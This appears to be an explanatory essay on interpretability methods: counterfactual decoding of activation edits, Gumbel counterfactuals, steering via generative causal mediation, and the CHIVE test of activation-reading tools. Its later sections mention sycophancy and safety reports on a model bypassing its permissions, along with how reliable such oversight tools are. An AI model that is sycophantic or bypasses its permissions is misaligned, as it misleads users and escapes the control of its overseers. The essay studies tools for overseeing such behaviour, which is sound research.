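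The edits changed the gender that annotators perceived. After MiMiC, annotators read 82% of the women's biographies as men's, up from 3%, and 86% of the men's as women's, up from 10%. After LEACE, which should remove gender entirely, annotators read 66% of the women's biographies as men's and only 8% as unclear. This is probably because English biographies are hard to write without pronouns, so the inverter had to generate some.

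Some of the unintended changes reflect associations in the encoder or the data. When the edit turned male doctors into women, the new text often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". Other changes are mistakes by the inverter, which tends to alter numbers and places. To separate the two kinds of change, Avitan and colleagues compare the counterfactuals with texts that the inverter reconstructs from unedited vectors. Even without an edit, reconstruction loses some information. A classifier trained to predict professions from the reconstructed texts was 81.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the original biographies. The wrong year for Wax is probably an inverter error, but the family law could come from either source.

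### If this activation had been different

Decoding an edited vector answers a different question from patching it. Causal theory distinguishes interventional from backtracking counterfactuals. An interventional counterfactual changes a variable's value but not its causes, which breaks the rule that normally sets the variable. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the rules and supposes that earlier conditions were different. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues have formalised backtracking counterfactuals for causal models.

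Suppose a barometer shows high pressure, and we ask what would have happened if it had shown low pressure. In an interventional counterfactual, someone moved the needle and the weather stayed the same, whereas in a backtracking counterfactual, the air pressure was lower, so a storm was more likely.

Activation patching is interventional because it edits an activation while leaving the input and all earlier activations unchanged. Looking for an input that would have produced the edited activation is backtracking. When the input changes, the network recomputes every activation by its usual rules, so they all change consistently.

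Patching an activation and changing the input it represents can give different outputs. Suppose the loan model also has a direct route from income to the score, so that $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + \frac{1}{2}x_1$. The refused applicant, with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000, then scores 2.5. Copying in an income activation of 6 raises the score to $6 - 2 + 1.5 = 5.5$, because the direct route still carries his real income. If his income had been £60,000, the score would have been $6 - 2 + 3 = 7$. Describing the patch as "what would have happened with an income of £60,000" is therefore wrong. Transformers have many such routes, since a patch at one word position leaves the other positions unchanged.

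### The round-trip check

A researcher can test a decoded input by running the model on it and comparing the activations. If $h$ is the original activation, $h^*$ the edited one and $\hat x$ the decoded input, a simple score is

$$r = \frac{\lVert f(\hat x) - h^* \rVert}{\lVert h^* - h \rVert}$$

This measure is 0 if the decoded input reproduces the edited state, and 1 if it comes no closer to that state than the original input. The inverter in *Intervention Lens* makes a similar comparison while it searches. A fuller check would also decode and re-encode the unedited state to measure the decoder's error.

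Even a perfect decoder can fail the check, because the edited state may not correspond to any input. In the earlier toy network, with hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, an original input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$. Setting $h_3$ to 5 changes this to $(1, 0, 5)$, with an output of 5. The input with the closest activations is 3, which gives $(3, 0, 3)$, an output of 3 and $r = 0.71$. An input of 5 would match the edited state's output, but its activations are further from that state. In language models an exact match is almost never possible, so the check needs a tolerance.

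A decoded input can also match the edited activation and still give a different output. In the loan model with the direct route, an income of £60,000 and a debt of £20,000 reproduce the patched state $(6, 1)$ exactly, so $r = 0$, but the score is 7 instead of 5.5. Comparing the outputs, or the activations at other layers and word positions, would reveal the difference.

Several inputs can produce the same state. Debts of £0 and £10,000 both give $h_2 = 0$, so either would pass the check, and the edit doesn't determine which one the decoder produces. A decoded text that passes can therefore contain details that the edit didn't cause.

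If the check fails, the decoded text is a poor description of what the edit did. The edit can still be useful, because some experiments need unnatural states.

### Regenerating a text with the same noise

A different way to make an edit readable is to let the edited model write. The difficulty is that language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ even without an edit. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this source of variation. They use the fact that adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every logit, then picking the token with the highest total, gives each token exactly its usual probability:

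$$w_t = \arg\max_w \bigl[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ at position $t$, and $u_t(w)$ is the noise. For a given model and prompt, the noise fully determines the text. The method has four steps:

1. Take a text that the original model wrote.
2. Infer noise that could have produced it. At each position, draw a total for the token that appeared, draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the logits.
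3. Edit the model.
4. Generate a text from the edited model with the same noise.

Suppose the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 3 and 1, and the inferred noise is 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so the original text contains "Paris". If the edit changes the logits to 2 and 1.5, the totals become 2.2 and 2.4, and the counterfactual text contains "Rome", even though the edited model still gives "Paris" a higher probability. Other noise values fit the original text and could produce "Paris" again after the edit, so one text has many possible counterfactuals.

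Ravfogel and colleagues tested five changes to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA3-8b. Two used MEMIT, which rewrites a fact by changing some of the model's weights. One changed the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the other changed its location for koalas from Australia to New Zealand. The other three steered a model towards honesty, steered it towards female biographies, and trained it to follow instructions.

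For each change, the original model completed 500 sentence openings from Wikipedia. A precise edit should leave nearly all of these texts unchanged. The MEMIT edits came closest, but they still changed the texts by 10–15% in edit distance, which measures how many insertions, deletions and replacements separate two strings. The other changes had larger effects. After instruction training, for example, a text about a weightlifter named Ahmed Hosny described him as a squash player instead.

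For texts about the Louvre itself, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. The counterfactuals also changed other details. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding year changed from 1308 to 1108.

Some of these differences are not side effects of the edit. Once a text says "Rome", a pope is a more likely founder, and the unedited model might continue in the same way. The noise is also fixed by position, so inserting one word pairs every later word with the noise previously used for the word after it. A useful control would put "Rome" into the original model's text and let that model continue with the same noise.

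### Why the noise model matters

The choice of Gumbel noise also affects the answer. Suppose a model draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and chooses A if the number is below 0.6, and B otherwise. A change then lowers the probability of A to 0.4. If the new rule is to choose A below 0.4, one third of the runs that gave A switch to B. If the new rule is to choose A above 0.6, all of them switch. Both rules give the same probabilities before and after the change, so no amount of sampling can show which one is right.

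With two options, Gumbel noise gives the first result. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other noise models are possible and justify theirs by its simplicity and long use in research on human choice.

For changed prompts, Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proposes running the model again without reusing the noise from the original run. In the example, 60% of the runs that gave A would then give B, because B now has a probability of 60% whatever the original output was. Beckers objects that Gumbel counterfactuals favour outputs close to the original. This is a drawback for counterfactual explanations, which need a clearly different output.

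That objection is convincing when the goal is to find which prompt would change the answer. Repeated runs also work with commercial models whose sampling method is secret. Shared noise is more useful for finding an edit's side effects, because random differences between runs could otherwise hide small effects.

### Preserving an action's meaning

Shared noise can also preserve an agent's choice of token when the token's meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to face the animal. A token-level method raises the probability of "2" because the agent chose "2" before, and so predicts that a cautious agent would become reckless.

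Their method adds a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action, in this case whether it is cautious or courageous:

1. Classify the observed action, and infer the noise behind its meaning instead of the noise behind its tokens.
2. Use that noise to predict $Y$ in the new situation.
3. Reweight the available actions so that they fit the prediction.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three options in the lion scene, and options 1 and 3 are cautious. If step 2 predicts caution with a probability of 0.9, option 2 falls to 0.1. Options 1 and 3 share the 0.9 in their original proportions, which gives 0.36 and 0.54. The method needs only samples from the model, and $Y$ can come from human labels, a trained classifier or another language model.

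Pona and colleagues compared it with the Gumbel method on two writing tasks. In one, an edit steered GPT-2 XL towards female biographies, and $Y$ was the person's profession. In the other, they replaced the last word of a prompt, and $Y$ was the emotion of the text that followed. The table shows how often the most likely profession or emotion changed, with trained classifiers supplying $Y$:

| Task | Abstract counterfactuals | Token-level counterfactuals |
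|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 5% | 37% |

The advantage was smaller when a language model generated the categories itself. The results were then 12% and 38% on the profession task, and 41% and 67% on the emotion task with Llama.

These results partly follow from the design, because the last step selects actions for their fit with $Y$. The pronoun counts are more informative, since the texts contained about as many female pronouns as the token-level ones, so preserving the profession didn't undo the gender edit. But the method can't reveal a side effect on whatever $Y$ represents. If the edit made the model turn engineers into nurses, an abstract counterfactual would tend to turn them back into engineers. The method is better suited to predicting how an agent with a certain disposition would act elsewhere than to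 checking an edit for damage.

### From a changed prompt to the components that respond

Researchers can also start with two prompts and look for the components that respond to the difference. Most patching experiments measure the effect on the next word, but asking for verse instead of prose affects the whole response. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur et al., 2026) introduces Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), which uses pairs of contrasting prompts with a long response to each. For long responses, the natural counterpart of the logit difference is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, each summed over its tokens.

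GCM ranks attention heads by how strongly they mediate the contrast between the responses, then steers the highest-ranked ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried three ways of ranking them: activation patching, attribution patching (a faster approximation that uses gradients) and knocking heads out. They compared these with choosing heads at random or choosing those from which a linear probe could best detect the concept.

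The tests used three chat models with about 11 to 14 billion parameters. The goals were to make the models refuse requests, to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and to turn prose into verse. A response counted as a success only if language-model judges gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance. The averages cover three steering methods and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads:

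| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 40% |
| Attribution patching | 40% |
| Linear probes | 34% |
| Random choice | 27% |
| Knockouts | 26% |

Steering worked much better with heads chosen by patching than with heads chosen by probes in some cases, but not in others. For verse in SOLAR-10.7B, one steering method succeeded 46% of the time with heads chosen by patching and 15% with heads chosen by probes. For verse in Qwen-14B, another method succeeded 20% of the time with patching and 45% with probes.

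Steering sometimes worked well without first finding the right heads. In Qwen-14B, steering every head at the lowest strength succeeded in 94% of the refusal and verse tests and all of the sycophancy tests. The results also transferred unevenly to other datasets, with success rates of 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. The experiments support using patching to choose a small set of heads, but being able to steer those heads is weak evidence that the model normally relies on them alone.

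### A test for tools that read activations

Changed prompts can also test whether reading a model's activations helps to explain its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built such a test with a pipeline called CHIVE:

1. The target model gives 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
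3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

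For the test, a predictor sees the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Renaming the parameters changed it by 83 points, so a claim about that edit counts as true. The false claims also describe edits that the agent thought worth trying, so the predictor can't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

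The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. One version saw only the conversation. The others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the strongest features of an activation, with a short description of each.

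None of the tools improved predictions about either target model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, whether the predictor was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Members of the team had helped develop two of the tools, and they tried to improve how the predictors used the tools, by hand and with an automated overnight search. Poor use of the tools therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though better tools or instructions might still help.

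The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. It helped with `randomNum`, where it described the model as probably generating an integer "between min and max". In other cases it missed the cause or misled the predictor.

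Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might simply approximate the experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on tools that only read activations, but it doesn't show whether patching would help.

The same experiments also provided training data. Two Qwen models learned to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus could. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did, and vice versa. There was no sign that the models were using information about their own activations that the other model lacked.

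On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that the company's safety reports sometimes use activation-reading tools to support claims such as that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The behaviours in the test were mostly simpler than those in the reports, so the tools may work better on the reports' behaviours. Until a test shows this, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive only, and checking them with interventions where possible.

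### Which claims an intervention can support

The gap between reading an activation and knowing its effect is part of a wider argument by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
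|---|---|---|---|
| Association | An activation predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activation changes the refusal rate | This edit affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, an edit would have made it refuse | A claim about that run | A claim about other prompts |

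Evidence at one level, such as association, doesn't establish a claim at the next, such as intervention. The questions in the CHIVE test were about interventions, but the tools gave evidence of association.

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims are still largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for activation edits in a model without random sampling. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit and observe the result, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Sampling makes a counterfactual claim harder to verify because the answer depends on the noise model.

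Claims about concepts are even harder to support. If an edit makes a model refuse a request, that doesn't show the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful. Showing this requires evidence that the edit made the model represent the request as harmful and changed nothing else that affects refusal.

"Counterfactual" also has more than one meaning in this debate. The conference abstract of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* equates counterfactuals with predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. Researchers can check such predictions by testing more inputs, as CHIVE does.

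The paper's other main concern is identifiability, or whether the evidence can rule out competing explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so only a test with a magnet can tell them apart. Sentiment and topic are similarly hard to distinguish if they always change together in a dataset, as income and debt did in one version of the loan model. Patching between a cheerful and a gloomy review of the same film would separate the two.
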